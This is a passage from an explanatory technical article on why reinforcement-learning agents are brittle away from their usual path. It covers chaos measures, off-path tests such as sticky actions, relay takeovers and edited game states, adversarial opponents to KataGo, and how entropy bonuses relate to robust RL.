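| Walker Run | 646 | 0.135 | 5 | 0.111 |
| Cheetah Run | 738 | 0.034 | 21 | 0.028 |

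At the rate for Walker Walk, a deviation of 0.0001 would reach 1 after about 57 steps. In practice, growth stops earlier or later depending on the shape of the system. In one of Young and Pugeault's examples, a SAC agent walked from starting positions that differed only in torso angle, by up to 0.0005 degrees either way. The runs diverged visibly after about 50 steps, and their total rewards varied significantly.

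Growing deviations don't necessarily make an agent fail. Walker Stand has the largest exponent in the table and nearly the maximum reward. In the systems with a positive λ, the sum of all the exponents was negative, which means neighbouring runs separate but stay within a limited region. Mathematicians call this *chaos*. For example, two walking robots can get completely out of step while both continue to walk well.

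To see whether the reward was also unstable, Young and Pugeault calculated an exponent for the sequence of rewards. It was positive on the four harder tasks but negative on the three simple ones, even for Dreamer V3, whose movements on the simple tasks were mildly chaotic. They found that some tiny changes to the starting state greatly reduced the total reward of an agent that did well on average.

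Missing data is unlikely to explain why tiny deviations grow along a path the agent has followed many times. This sensitivity makes successive runs differ, which may even broaden the agent's data somewhat. Young and Pugeault did not compare agents that explored for different lengths of time, so their experiment can't show whether ending exploration makes policies more chaotic.

The penalty in the last column changes what the agent optimises. Dreamer V3 uses its model to predict three possible futures from the same state, and the penalty is larger when those futures differ more. In Walker Stand, the penalty cut λ by more than half but lowered reward by about 11 points. When Young and Pugeault added noise to the observations, it improved performance on four of six tasks and made little difference on the other two. An agent can therefore become less sensitive without anyone deliberately widening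 the range of its data.

The objection about damping holds when the system and policy together shrink deviations over the whole range that disturbances produce. This is most plausible when the task is to hold a simple system at a fixed point, or when a low-level controller does the stabilising. A negative exponent is not sufficient evidence of this, because it describes only very small deviations. In the one-dimensional example, the policy that outputs zero beyond 0.1 has a negative exponent near the target but still fails after a push to 0.11. Damping also can't help if the first deviation is irreversible, as when a kart drives off the edge of its track.

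### Small changes to the policy

A small change to the policy's parameters slightly alters the action at every step, so its effect can grow much as the effect of a series of small pushes would. The *return landscape* maps each setting of the parameters to the return it earns, which shows how such changes affect the return.

*Policy Optimization in a Noisy Neighborhood* (Rahn, D'Oro and colleagues, 2023) found that popular algorithms for continuous control pass through "noisy neighborhoods" of this landscape, where a single update can lead to a wide range of returns. Researchers can measure this range by making many single updates from the same starting policy, each with a different batch of data, and recording the returns. *Moments Matter* (2026) treats the spread of these returns as a useful indicator of instability but warns that estimating it directly takes a lot of computation.

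The Lyapunov exponent λ helps explain why the landscape can be so rough. The effect of a small change grows like e^(λt), while discounting reduces the weight of later rewards by γ^t. The total effect stays in proportion to the change only if the weights shrink faster than the effect grows, which requires λ < −ln γ. Young and Pugeault cite *Fractal Landscapes in Policy Optimization* (2023), which proves that the landscape can be fractal when λ exceeds this limit, with sharp variations at every scale.

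With γ at 0.99, the limit is only 0.01, so all seven Dreamer V3 exponents in the table exceed it. For Walker Walk, the theory guarantees only that the change in return is at most proportional to the change in parameters raised to the power 0.06. Making the parameter change a million times smaller would reduce that bound by a factor of only about 2.4.

Rahn and colleagues developed a procedure that moves a policy through parameter space away from noisy neighbourhoods to make it more robust.

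The training algorithm also affects how much parameter change a policy can tolerate. *Continual Reinforcement Learning with Neuroevolution* (2026) made 64 copies of each trained policy and randomly changed their parameters by increasing amounts until the copies could no longer do the task. Policies trained with evolution strategies tolerated changes 2.2 to 5.7 times as large as PPO policies did, depending on the definition of failure. This is probably because evolution strategies test randomly altered copies throughout training, which favours policies that still perform well when their parameters change. The result does not show that these policies would also cope better with a physical push.

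## What tests away from the usual path have found

Researchers usually score an agent from the same starting states it trained on, so the score mostly reflects its behaviour on the usual path. To measure brittleness, a tester has to put the agent somewhere it would not have gone by itself.

| Method | What the tester does | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Random waiting | Makes the agent do nothing for a random number of steps at the start | Has no effect in some games |
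| Human starts | Starts the agent partway through a person's game | People may play for fun and ignore the score |
| Sticky actions | Sometimes repeats the agent's previous action | Mostly causes short delays |
| *k* random actions | Lets the agent play, then takes *k* random actions | May lead back to the path, or to certain failure |
| Agent swaps | Starts the agent partway through another agent's run | The two agents may behave alike |
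| Pushes | Applies a force to a robot's body | A hard push may leave no way to recover |
| Edited states | Changes one element of a game directly | Normal play may never produce the result |

A good test state is off the agent's usual path, but a competent policy could still recover from it. Random actions can put the agent beyond recovery, since even one step on a narrow ledge could be fatal, or they can leave it too close to its usual path. In a long corridor, for example, 20 random steps left or right take an agent less than four squares from its starting point on average, and 18 per cent of the time they return it to exactly where it started.

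In agent swaps, the tester can let the first agent continue from the same state to show that success was possible. For edited states, the tester can train a second agent on the edited version to see what return is achievable. Without such a check, a low score can reflect the starting state rather than the agent's ability. *Revisiting the Arcade Learning Environment* gives the example of Pong, where an agent can score 21 points in a full game but can't reach 21 if it takes over late, however well it plays.

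### Why Atari tests changed

The Brute, which memorised button presses in deterministic games, beat the best learning method of the time in 45 of 55 Atari games under an earlier scoring protocol. A high score was therefore poor evidence that an agent could handle a disturbance.

Researchers had already tried several ways to discourage memorising. Random waiting and human starts change only the beginning of the game. The rest is still deterministic, and methods like the Brute still do well. Random actions disturb the whole game, but they can also ruin a good policy. In Q\*bert, for example, one wrong jump can take the character off the pyramid.

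*Revisiting the Arcade Learning Environment* recommends sticky actions, which give the emulator a 25 per cent chance on each frame of repeating the previous action instead of switching to the new one. The new action takes effect immediately three quarters of the time. Agents commonly choose an action once every four frames, so the chance that the emulator ignores it for all four is 0.25⁴, or 0.4 per cent. These delays are enough to spoil a memorised sequence, but they seldom take a competent player far from its usual path.

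In the game Asterix, sticky actions cut the Brute's average score from 6,909 to 308, while DQN's fell only from 3,501 to 3,123. However, these averages come from the last 100 episodes of training, when DQN had already trained with sticky actions for millions of frames. The comparison therefore doesn't show how a DQN trained without sticky actions would perform once they were introduced.

An experiment by Hausknecht and Stone (2015), which the same paper reproduces, comes closer to testing this. They evolved some game-playing networks in deterministic games and others with random disturbances. The first group did significantly worse under several kinds of mild randomness. The second group scored lower in the deterministic games but coped better with the randomness.

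The deterministic protocol is now mainly of historical interest, although it still matters for reading older scores.

### Robots that fall after a push

Rajeswaran, Lowrey and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Generalization and Simplicity in Continuous Control*, trained simulated robots to walk, hop and swim using policies much simpler than the usual neural networks. One kind of policy set each motor's torque to a weighted sum of observations such as joint positions and velocities. The other first passed the observations through a fixed set of sine waves with random settings, and it outscored earlier neural networks on five of six standard tasks.

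The walker walked very well when it started upright and close to its normal gait, but after a small push it fell and could not get up. The swimmer could not turn back after a change of heading. In the standard tasks, the robots always start in nearly the same posture, and the episode ends if the walker or hopper falls, so those two never practise getting up.

The walker was still exploring at the end of training, because its policy added random noise to every action and some of that noise remained. The simpler walker policy scored 4,881 with the noise and 5,234 without it. Small random actions evidently had not taught the walker to recover from a push.

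Rajeswaran and colleagues then changed the tasks so that the walker began some episodes lying on the ground, falls no longer ended an episode, and the reward included a term for keeping the torso at the right height. They also made the robots heavier or weaker. Under these conditions, the walker and the hopper learned to get up and move off.

To test recovery, they pushed the walker and the hopper for half a second and turned the swimmer by up to 90 degrees, then measured how far each robot travelled. For the walker and hopper, they compared three kinds of training:

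- episodes that ended when the robot fell;
- episodes that continued after a fall but always started in nearly the same posture;
- episodes that started in a variety of postures.

Starting the robots from varied states during training gave the best results. Nobody had pushed them during training, so their ability to recover came from the states they had visited. This supports the claim that broader data would have prevented the failure. It also shows that policies other than deep neural networks can be brittle.

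The number of starting states an agent needs to train on depends on the task. Zhang, Ballas and Pineau (2018), in *A Dissection of Overfitting and Generalization in Continuous Reinforcement Learning*, trained agents on between 1 and 100 starting states and tested them on 100 others. About ten were enough for Acrobot, in which a two-link pendulum has to swing upwards. Five were enough for Thrower, in which the agent throws a ball into a box. When there were five boxes and the agent had to hit a particular one, even 100 starting states left a gap between training and test scores.

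The Thrower agents were also tested from more extreme starting states and with noisy sensors. The table shows their average returns, where values closer to 0 are better.

| Starting states in training | Ordinary test starts | Starts multiplied by 100 | Sensor noise with variance 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −101 | −110 | −115 |
| 2 | −75 | −85 | −100 |
| 5 | −53 | −65 | −106 |
| 10 | −54 | −71 | −103 |
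| 100 | −50 | −59 | −94 |

Training on 100 starting states instead of one raised the return by about 51 points when the agent was tested from either ordinary or extreme starts, but by only 21 points when its sensors were noisy. Extreme starts lowered both agents' returns by about 9 points, so the extra training states made the agent better at the task but no less sensitive to an extreme start.

Each starting state also put the box in a different place. An agent trained on one starting state never saw the box anywhere else, and it could not have moved the box by exploring more. Its poor test score therefore partly reflects a failure to handle a new task.

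### A video game with one line filled in

*Measuring and Characterizing Generalization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Witty, Lee and colleagues, 2018) divides states into three groups. *On-policy* states are those the agent reaches with a probability above some small threshold when it follows its own policy from the normal start. *Off-policy* states, which correspond to off-path states, are those some other policy could reach from the same start. *Unreachable* states are valid, but no policy can reach them from the normal start.

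To do well in any of these groups, an agent has to earn nearly the best possible return and also predict its own return accurately. The *value estimate error* measures the second requirement:

v̂(s) − v_π(s),

where v̂(s) is the return the agent predicts from state s and v_π(s) is the average return it actually gets. A positive error means the agent is too optimistic.

Witty and colleagues tested these abilities in Amidar, an Atari game similar to Pac-Man. The player moves along a grid of lines, earns points the first time it covers each segment, and must avoid five enemies. They built a copy of the game that let them edit its state. Their main agent was an improved DQN, trained for about 50 million actions until its reward levelled off.

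The researchers created off-path states using human play, swaps with other agents, and 10 or 20 random actions partway through a game. They created unreachable states by editing the board before play began. They filled in one to four line segments, moved the player, added a segment, removed some enemies, or shifted one enemy along its route.

In one example, filling in a single segment cut the agent's reward to about a tenth, even though it left the board closer to completion. Overall, filling in segments and moving the player hurt the agent's performance most. After these edits, the agent mostly stood still and often lost without covering a single segment.

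Witty and colleagues trained a separate agent on each kind of edit to check that the edited games were still playable. These agents earned 77 per cent of the original agent's normal reward with filled segments and 90 per cent with a moved player, so a learner could do well in both. The agent trained with enemies removed earned only 14 per cent, even though the game should have been easier, so its score is a poor guide to what a competent policy could earn.

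The original agent consistently overestimated the value of states that were off its usual path or unreachable, but its errors in normal play were small and centred on zero. The network's internal representations of the most damaging edited states were also far from those of its training data. This differs from policy confounding, in which a network treats importantly different states as the same, because here a small and mostly harmless change made the network represent a familiar board very differently.

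### Taking over from another agent

Lan, Zhang and Hsieh (2023), in *Can Agents Run Relay Race with Strangers?*, swapped agents on a much larger scale. They trained 160 agents, ten for each combination of four algorithms and four simulated robots. The algorithms were SAC, TD3, PPO and a version of PPO made robust to small changes in its observations.

In the *relay evaluation* by Lan and colleagues, one agent controls the robot first and another takes over partway through. For each first agent, they recorded 200 runs, kept the 100 with the highest returns, and took five states from each of those runs. The second agent failed if the simulator ended the run within the next 500 steps, usually because the robot had fallen. As a check, they also measured how often the first agents failed when continuing from their own states.

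Each cell below gives the percentage of failures when agents continued from their own states, followed by the percentage when they took over from other agents trained with the same algorithm.

| Robot | SAC | TD3 | PPO | Hardened PPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Humanoid | 0.9 → 38.0 | 0.6 → 60.5 | 3.9 → 81.6 | 0.1 → 77.0 |
| Walker2d | 0.8 → 26.9 | 0.3 → 36.9 | 0.0 → 70.1 | 0.6 → 76.2 |
| Hopper | 0.4 → 32.6 | 0.5 → 19.8 | 0.9 → 56.5 | 0.0 → 39.5 |
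| Ant | 0.6 → 2.7 | 1.1 → 10.0 | 1.0 → 3.5 | 1.3 → 3.8 |

Taking over from an agent trained with a different algorithm could be even harder. On Humanoid, TD3 agents failed 96.2 per cent of the time when they took over from a hardened PPO agent. Only Ant had average failure rates of 10 per cent or less in every combination. It has four legs and is harder to knock over, so an agent can be in an unfamiliar position without much risk of failing.

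Results varied widely between pairs of agents. For SAC agents taking over from each other on Humanoid, the average failure rate was 38 per cent, with a standard deviation of 34 percentage points.

The simulator's rule for ending a run doesn't explain the failures. Lan and colleagues let the Humanoid runs continue and counted a failure only if the return was below 500. A successful run would have earned about 2,800. SAC agents still failed in 31 per cent of the runs they took over from other SAC agents.

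Each agent usually held the robot's upper body in a fixed posture while balancing, but the posture differed between agents, even those trained with the same algorithm. When one agent took over from another, it had to move the robot into its own posture without losing balance. Most failures came within the first 100 steps.

SAC's value estimates partly predicted failure on Humanoid. The average estimate was about 590 in the agent's own states. When the agent took over from other SAC agents, the average was 305 in states where it went on to succeed and 103 in states where it went on to fail. This is compatible with the finding that the Amidar agents were too optimistic off their path, because an estimate can be too high and still be lower than usual.

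### Why protection against observation attacks was not enough

The hardened PPO agents can work normally when an attacker slightly alters their observations. They failed less often than ordinary PPO agents on Humanoid and Hopper, but slightly more often on Walker2d. Lan and colleagues conclude that coping with takeovers is a different problem from coping with altered observations.

The one-dimensional system x′ = 1.2x + u helps show how a false sensor reading differs from a real change in state. Suppose the true distance from the target is 0.05 and an attacker makes the sensor read 0.06. The best action stays the same, so the policy should ignore the difference. If another agent hands over the system at a true distance of 0.4, the best action changes and the policy has to respond. Training against small false readings makes a policy steadier around the states it already visits but gives it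 little practice in states far from them.

### Whether exploration explains the failures

The first agent's success in a relay evaluation shows that the test states were recoverable, but not why the second agent could not recover. Lan and colleagues suggest that SAC had the lowest failure rates because its entropy bonus encourages exploration. SAC did fail less often than TD3 in 15 of the 16 combinations of robot and first agent, but the two algorithms also differ in other ways. The comparison with PPO is even weaker because PPO trained for one million steps and SAC for three million.

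SAC and TD3 also normally keep some randomness in their actions throughout training, so their high failure rates make it unlikely that the end of exploration fully explains the brittleness.

To vary exploration directly, Witty and colleagues trained some Amidar agents with 30 or 50 random actions at the start of every episode, before the usual ε-greedy play. The agent trained with 50 random actions did better than the original in every test. It earned almost twice the original's reward from human starts and on the edited boards. With one enemy shifted, it did nearly as well as an agent trained on that version of the game.

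This is causal evidence that more varied experience reduces brittleness, although Witty and colleagues describe the effects of their training changes as "minor and sometimes counterintuitive", and a very low score can still be low after doubling. Random opening moves work much like varied starting states, so we can't tell from this experiment whether exploring later in the episode would have had the same effect.

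Lan and colleagues trained new SAC agents that began about 90 per cent of their episodes from states reached by other SAC agents. They then tested the new agents by having them take over from agents not used in training. The table shows the failure rates on Humanoid after takeovers from SAC agents.

| Other agents supplying starting states | Failure rate |
|---|---|
| None | 38.0% |
| 1 | 55.7% |
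| 2 | 41.5% |
| 4 | 24.0% |
| 8 | 11.4% |
| 16 | 13.2% |

The failure rate fell to less than a third of the original when eight agents supplied states. Using states from only one agent raised it, possibly because the new agent overfitted to that agent's way of running. Self-Trajectory Augmentation, which restarts an agent from its own past states, also greatly reduced failures.

Storing more of the agent's own past data helped much less. Lan and colleagues gave SAC a replay buffer that kept all three million training steps instead of the latest million. After takeovers from SAC agents, the failure rate fell only from 38.0 to 34.1 per cent on Humanoid, and it rose from 26.9 to 41.3 per cent on Walker2d. The loss of old data therefore can't explain most of these failures.

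A likely reason is that the old data came from the wrong states. An agent's early attempts often end in falls, and small random variations on its later gait rarely put it in another agent's posture. The agent would probably still lack much of the missing experience even if exploration had never faded.

There is also some evidence that brittleness grows late in training. In *Investigating Generalisation in Continuous Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Zhao, Sigaud and colleagues (2019) tested a PPO walker under noise and altered conditions at intervals during training. Its training return and test performance rose together at first, but it began to overfit as training continued. Witty and colleagues likewise found that stopping training earlier gave slightly better results off the agent's usual path. Narrowing training data could explain both findings, but so could the network fitting the exact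 training conditions more and more closely.

Zhao and colleagues compared seven versions of PPO on five tasks under four kinds of disturbance. In 18 of the 20 combinations, versions with higher training returns tended to be less robust. With only seven versions in each comparison, the weaker correlations between return and robustness mean little, but the strongest was −0.95. Choosing an agent by its training return alone could therefore mean choosing one of the more brittle ones.

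The exact failure rates in these experiments are specific to algorithms and benchmarks from 2017 to 2023, but the problem persists in newer work, such as the 2026 drone-racing experiments by Green and colleagues.

### Opponents that exploit Go programs

Pushing a robot tests how an agent copes with a particular disturbance, whereas an opponent trained to beat that agent can search for the disturbance that harms it most. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) trained such an opponent against KataGo, then the strongest publicly available Go program. In Go, players take turns placing stones and capture groups by surrounding them. KataGo learned by playing against itself and chooses moves by combining a neural network with a search through possible continuations.

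Wang and colleagues trained an adversary in games against fixed copies of KataGo, starting with weaker versions and moving on to stronger ones as it learned to win. When the adversary looked ahead, it used KataGo's network to predict KataGo's replies. It could make only legal moves and could not otherwise alter KataGo's input.

The first adversary won 99.9 per cent of its games against KataGo playing without search, after training with 0.13 per cent of the computing power used to train KataGo. It got KataGo to pass too early, which ended the game while the adversary was ahead under the scoring rules. Wang and colleagues blocked this strategy and trained a second adversary, which led KataGo to lose a large, ring-shaped group of stones.

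The second adversary won more than 97 per cent of its games when KataGo used enough search to be superhuman, and 72 per cent when KataGo examined ten million positions per move. The adversary lost to amateurs, so it had found a specific weakness in KataGo without becoming a strong Go player. Human experts learned to use the same strategy to beat KataGo and several other superhuman programs.

These results fit the idea that a policy can perform poorly in states it can reach but seldom visited in training. Novices can easily learn to defend against the ring attack, so KataGo's losses were avoidable. But the adversary chose every move to exploit KataGo, which is very different from a single small push. Its 97 per cent win rate shows that an opponent can reach the weakness reliably, but not how often KataGo would run into it against an ordinary opponent.

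Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested three defences, and newly trained adversaries beat all of them.

The first defence was to include ring positions in training. From December 2022, KataGo's developer started some of its practice games from such positions, at first 0.08 per cent and later a few tenths of a per cent. The resulting networks defended well against the original adversary, but a new adversary won 65 per cent of games against the December 2023 network. The developer added examples of that attack too, but another adversary won 56 per cent of games against the May 2024 network, even though KataGo examined 65,536 positions per move. A separate attack used no ring and led KataGo to give away two stones.

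For the second defence, Tseng and colleagues alternated between training KataGo and training an adversary for nine rounds. In each round, KataGo played 18 per cent of its games against the latest adversary. The final version could usually beat every adversary it had trained against, but the adversary trained after the last round won 42 per cent of games when KataGo examined 65,536 positions per move. Another adversary won 81 per cent of games when KataGo examined 512 positions per move, but only 4 per cent at 4,096, so the defence offered some protection.

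The third defence replaced KataGo's convolutional network, which combines small local patterns, with a vision transformer, which can relate distant parts of the board directly. The new program reached top human level but lost 78 per cent of games to an adversary that used a ring attack. The convolutional design therefore can't be the sole cause of the weakness.

Tseng and colleagues think self-play is a likely cause, because an opponent with the same strength and way of reasoning may discourage exploration. They did not test this by training a program against more varied opponents. Their results show that broader data can fix a known weakness while leaving close variants of it unfixed. People find the ring attacks about equally easy to defend against, but training KataGo on some of them did not reliably protect it against the others.

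Covering many more variants would require finding them with less computing power. In the nine-round experiment, training the adversaries took 18 times as much computing power as training the defender. *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (2025) describes a faster method, MADRID, which searches, without training an opponent, for a diverse set of situations in which an agent fails.

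## What entropy and exploration noise protect against

Random actions during training can protect an agent in two ways. They can take it to unfamiliar states, where it learns what to do, and they can teach it to avoid states where a slip would have serious consequences. The second protection matters because an agent that knows the best action in every state can still be brittle if it leaves itself no room for error.

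### A perfect policy at the edge of a cliff

A standard textbook problem, the cliff walk, shows how this can happen. In the version in *Numerical Computing with Python*, the grid has 4 rows and 12 columns. The agent starts in the bottom left corner, the goal is in the bottom right corner, and the ten squares between them are a cliff. The agent loses 1 point for each move. If it steps off the cliff, it loses 100 points and goes back to the start. The shortest route runs along the edge and takes 13 moves.

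Suppose a Q-learning agent has explored enough to learn the best move from every square. It still walks along the edge, because that route scores highest when every move works as intended. If 10 per cent of its actions become random, with all four directions equally likely, it has a 2.5 per cent chance of stepping off at each of the ten squares along the edge. Ignoring other slips, the chance that it falls before it gets past the cliff is 1 − 0.975¹⁰, or about 22 per cent. It may fall again after returning to the start, so falls lower its score by an average of about 29 points per episode. A route one row higher takes only two more moves, and an agent on that route falls only if it slips down twice in a row.

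This agent is brittle because of *thin margins*, while the agents in earlier examples were mostly brittle because of *ignorance*. A tester can tell the two apart by starting the agent on squares it doesn't normally visit. An ignorant agent does badly there, but this one takes the best route from every square. Contrary to the fourth claim, broader data from more exploration wouldn't have changed the agent's behaviour or prevented the failure, because the route along the edge is the best one for the task it trained on.

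When a policy leaves thin margins, we should measure its brittleness over the whole episode, by comparing it with a policy that takes a safer route to allow for slips. A comparison that starts after the agent has stepped off the cliff would show nothing wrong, because by then no policy can avoid the penalty.

### Why SARSA keeps its distance

SARSA is an on-policy relative of Q-learning. Its update uses the estimate for the action the agent actually takes next, which is sometimes random, rather than the highest estimate at the next square. Its values for the edge squares therefore include the penalty for occasionally falling, and with ε at 0.1 it learns a longer route through the upper part of the grid.

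This safety margin lasts only as long as the noise. For small ε, an agent on the edge loses about 265ε points per episode to falls, including the moves it has to repeat. The higher route loses 2 extra points, so the edge becomes the better choice again once ε drops below about 0.8 per cent. If SARSA keeps learning while ε fades to 0, it ends up on the edge. Ending exploration can therefore make an agent brittle even if it has forgotten nothing and its data still cover every square.

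*On-Policy Learning*, a section of an online textbook, gives an example using values learned by SARSA. In one state, going up leads towards a dangerous area and going right avoids it. With 20 per cent random actions, going right is worth 9.27 and going up 7.90. With 10 per cent, going up is worth more, at 13.95 compared with 13.04 for going right.

An operator can keep the safety margin by training SARSA with ε fixed at 0.1, then switching off both learning and random actions at deployment. In the cliff-walking task, an agent that learned this way to walk one row above the edge would score −15 instead of −13 and survive any single slip.

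Noise provides this margin only if the learner accounts for the reward lost to it. Q-learning and DDPG explore with random actions, but they estimate the return the agent would get without them. They can therefore learn about more states without learning to avoid dangerous ones. SARSA, PPO and SAC estimate the value of the noisy behaviour. Even then, the margin is only as large as the training noise requires. A gust that moved the agent two squares at once would still blow it off the cliff from the higher route.

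### Planning for the worst case

Instead of relying on exploration noise, a designer can state which disturbances the agent should withstand. A *Markov decision process* is the standard mathematical description of a task, with its states, actions, rewards and transition probabilities. In a *robust* Markov decision process, the rewards r and transition probabilities P are uncertain, and the designer specifies a set of possibilities for each. The agent then looks for the policy with the best worst case:

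max over π of min over (P, r) of J(π, P, r),

where J is the expected return. We can think of the minimum as the choice of an adversary who sees the policy and then picks the rewards and dynamics that hurt it most.

Suppose the set for the cliff walk contains a calm world and a gusty one, where the wind replaces 2.5 per cent of moves with a move down. The edge route scores −13 in calm conditions but about −44 in gusts. The route one row higher scores −15 and about −16. A robust agent judges each route by its worst score, so it takes the higher one, even though that route scores 2 points less in calm conditions. It makes this choice even if it never takes a random action, because the set includes the gusty world.

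This objective concerns the worst case, unlike domain randomization, which trains for good average performance across many environments. Solving it directly usually requires a second optimization to find the adversary's choice. But an entropy bonus provides some of this protection without an explicit adversary.

### How an entropy bonus solves a robust problem

*Maximum-entropy reinforcement learning* adds policy entropy to the reward at every step, so the agent maximizes the expected sum of

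r(s, a) + αH(π(·|s)),

where α sets the weight of the entropy. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook, describes the aim as finding a policy with a high return that stays as random as possible among similarly good actions. SAC is the best-known algorithm of this kind.

Eysenbach and Levine (2021), in *Maximum Entropy RL (Provably) Solves Some Robust RL Problems*, proved that this objective is equivalent to a worst case over a certain set of rewards. One of their examples has a single decision between two actions, with rewards of 2 and 1. An adversary may reduce these rewards by c₁ and c₂, subject to a limit on

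log(e^c₁ + e^c₂).

If the limit is log 4, or about 1.39, the adversary can reduce both rewards by 0.69, or reduce one by 1.10 and leave the other alone. It can also reduce one by almost 1.39 if it greatly increases the other. Against a policy that picks the two actions with probabilities p₁ and p₂, its best choice is to reduce reward i by cᵢ = log(4pᵢ), so it reduces the reward most for the action the agent uses most. The worst-case return is then the ordinary return plus the policy's entropy, minus log 4.

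| Probability of the better action | Ordinary return | Entropy | Worst-case return |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.00 | 0 | 0.61 |
| 0.73 | 1.73 | 0.58 | 0.93 |
| 0.5 | 1.50 | 0.69 | 0.81 |

The middle row is the maximum-entropy policy for α = 1, which picks each action with probability proportional to e^r. Against this policy, the adversary's best choice leaves both actions worth 0.93, so neither is a weak point. Since log 4 is the same for every policy, maximizing return plus entropy also maximizes the worst-case return.

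The equivalence holds only if the agent acts randomly. If an operator makes the deployed agent always take the trained policy's most probable action, the worst case in this example drops from 0.93 to 0.61. The agent may still benefit from what it learned while acting randomly, but the proof no longer applies.

### When the dynamics change

For changed dynamics, Eysenbach and Levine proved a lower bound instead of an exact equivalence. To do well on a positive reward r under many possible dynamics, the agent should train with a more pessimistic reward,

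r̄ = (1/T) log r(s, a) + H[s′ | s, a],

where T is the length of the episode and the second term measures how unpredictable the next state is. The logarithm makes very low rewards count heavily. The second term favours places where the environment is already noisy, because the adversary has more trouble exploiting the agent there. If π is the policy, p the original dynamics and J the maximum-entropy objective with α = 1, then

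min over p̃ of J(π, p̃, r) ≥ exp(J(π, p, r̄) + log T).

The altered dynamics p̃ must stay within a budget. A change uses more of the budget when it makes a previously likely transition unlikely, and the adversary can concentrate its changes in a few states or spread them over many. Eysenbach and Levine show that the budget is at least as large as the policy's total entropy, so a larger α protects against larger changes.

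If an agent is trained on the ordinary reward r, the bound holds only for a different reward, not for r. Computing r̄ can require knowledge of the dynamics, unless the environment is equally noisy everywhere. The bound also covers a different set of changes from those that control engineers usually consider, and Eysenbach and Levine leave open whether the protection extends to those.

*If MaxEnt RL is the Answer, What is the Question?* (2019), an earlier paper by the same researchers, proves a result in the other direction. For any set of possible rewards, there is a single reward function for which maximum-entropy learning produces a robust policy. However, the proof constructs this reward from the robust policy, so finding the reward this way requires solving the robust problem first.

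### Robots with more than one route

Eysenbach and Levine tested the idea by comparing SAC with TD3, which learns a deterministic policy. In one task, a simulated robot arm pushed a puck to a goal. TD3 always pushed it along the same route, while SAC used many. When the researchers put a new obstacle in the way, TD3 almost always hit it, but SAC often pushed the puck around it.

In another test, they moved the puck after the first 20 steps of the episode. Agents with different values of α did about equally well without this disturbance, but only the one with the largest α coped with larger displacements. This is better evidence about entropy than the comparison with TD3, because SAC and TD3 differ in ways other than entropy.

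In a third task, the robot had to insert a peg into a hole, and an algorithm searched for the displacement of the hole that would most reduce the robot's success. Both kinds of agent succeeded almost every time when the displacement was small. Only the maximum-entropy agent still succeeded at 1.5 and 2 centimetres, and neither succeeded at larger displacements.

A navigation task shows how an entropy bonus differs from adding the same amount of noise everywhere. The agent had to pass some penalty regions early on and then cross open space. The maximum-entropy policy was precise near the penalty regions and more random afterwards. When the researchers added an L-shaped obstacle, it often found a way around. Adding constant noise to an ordinary policy could also get the agent around the obstacle, but the noise sent it into the penalty regions too.

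An obstacle can change the environment more than the bound allows. If it prevents a transition that used to happen, the size of the change is infinite by the bound's measure, so no finite limit covers it. The agents' success with obstacles is therefore an experimental result that the guarantee does not explain.

### Policy entropy and state entropy

An agent can have high policy entropy and still use only one route. Suppose two doors lead to separate corridors, each 20 squares long and ending at the goal. An agent moves forward by pressing either of two buttons. Agent A always takes the left corridor but picks a button at random on every square. Agent B picks a door at random, then always presses the same button.

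A's total policy entropy in the corridor is about 13.9 (20 × 0.69), while B's is 0.69, from its single choice of door. But B has the higher state entropy, log 40 = 3.69 compared with log 20 = 3.00, because it spreads its visits over 40 corridor squares and A visits only 20. If someone blocks the left corridor, A always fails, while B still gets through half the time.

Ashlag, Koren and colleagues (2025), in *State Entropy Regularization for Robust Reinforcement Learning*, analysed what happens when the agent maximizes expected return plus αH(d^π), where H(d^π) is its state entropy. Their Theorem 3.1 gives the corresponding worst case:

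min over r̃ of E[r̃] = E[r] + α(H(d^π) − log S) − ε,

where S is the number of states and ε is now the adversary's budget. The adversary can choose any rewards r̃ that satisfy

α log[(1/S) Σ exp((r^π(s) − r̃^π(s))/α)] ≤ ε,

where the sum runs over all states and r^π(s) is the policy's average reward in state s. The proof resembles the two-action example, with states in place of actions. Now the adversary takes most from the states the agent visits most, so the agent does better in the worst case if it doesn't depend on a few of them.

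With policy entropy, the worst-case change to the reward depends only on how likely the agent is to take each action in a given state, while with state entropy it depends on where the agent goes over the whole episode. Ashlag and colleagues call the adversary locally informed in the first case and globally informed in the second.

The weight α determines how much the adversary can concentrate the damage in a few states. As α approaches 0, the adversary can't reduce the average reward of any state by more than ε. As α grows without limit, only the mean reduction across all states has to stay below ε. With 100 states and ε = 0.1, the adversary could then reduce the average reward of a single state by up to 10 points.

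High state entropy doesn't guarantee separate routes, because the entropy depends on how the designer defines a state. Suppose A's corridor is two squares wide and A wanders between the two sides. If its visits are evenly spread over all 40 squares, its state entropy equals B's, but a wall across the corridor would still stop it every time.

### Walls, scattered obstacles and a moving goal

Ashlag and colleagues tested the difference on an 8 × 8 grid. Agents trained with no obstacles, starting in the top left corner and earning a reward of 1 for reaching the goal in the bottom right. The researchers compared agents with no entropy bonus, agents with a policy entropy bonus, and agents with both policy and state entropy bonuses. They chose the largest bonuses that lowered the return on the original task by less than 5 per cent. They trained each type with 25 random seeds, ran each agent for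 200 episodes per test, and made three kinds of change:

- A vertical wall six squares long blocked part of the grid. Agents with the state entropy bonus did much better than both other types.
- Seven obstacles, each one square in size, appeared at random places. Both entropy bonuses helped, with policy entropy alone slightly ahead.
- The goal moved to a random square. Policy entropy helped, and adding state entropy helped more, especially when the new goal was far from the old one.

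They also repeated the puck-pushing test with three blocks, each 3 centimetres wide, across the best route. The agents with the state entropy bonus again got the puck to the goal most often. As the researchers increased this bonus, success with the blocks in place rose and then levelled off.

Since these agents also had a policy entropy bonus, either bonus could have been responsible. Ashlag and colleagues therefore trained an already trained policy for another 2 million steps with only the state entropy bonus. Its policy entropy fell considerably, but its state entropy did not, and it still handled the obstacle about as well as before. This suggests that state entropy was the main cause, although training with state entropy alone from the start was unstable.

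The tests don't show whether the agents succeeded because they had learned more or because their actions varied more. An agent that spreads its visits more widely in training learns more about how to act in unusual places, but it may also get past a wall because it sometimes takes another route. To separate these explanations, a tester could start the agents from off-path states and have them always choose their most probable action.

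### What an entropy bonus cannot guarantee

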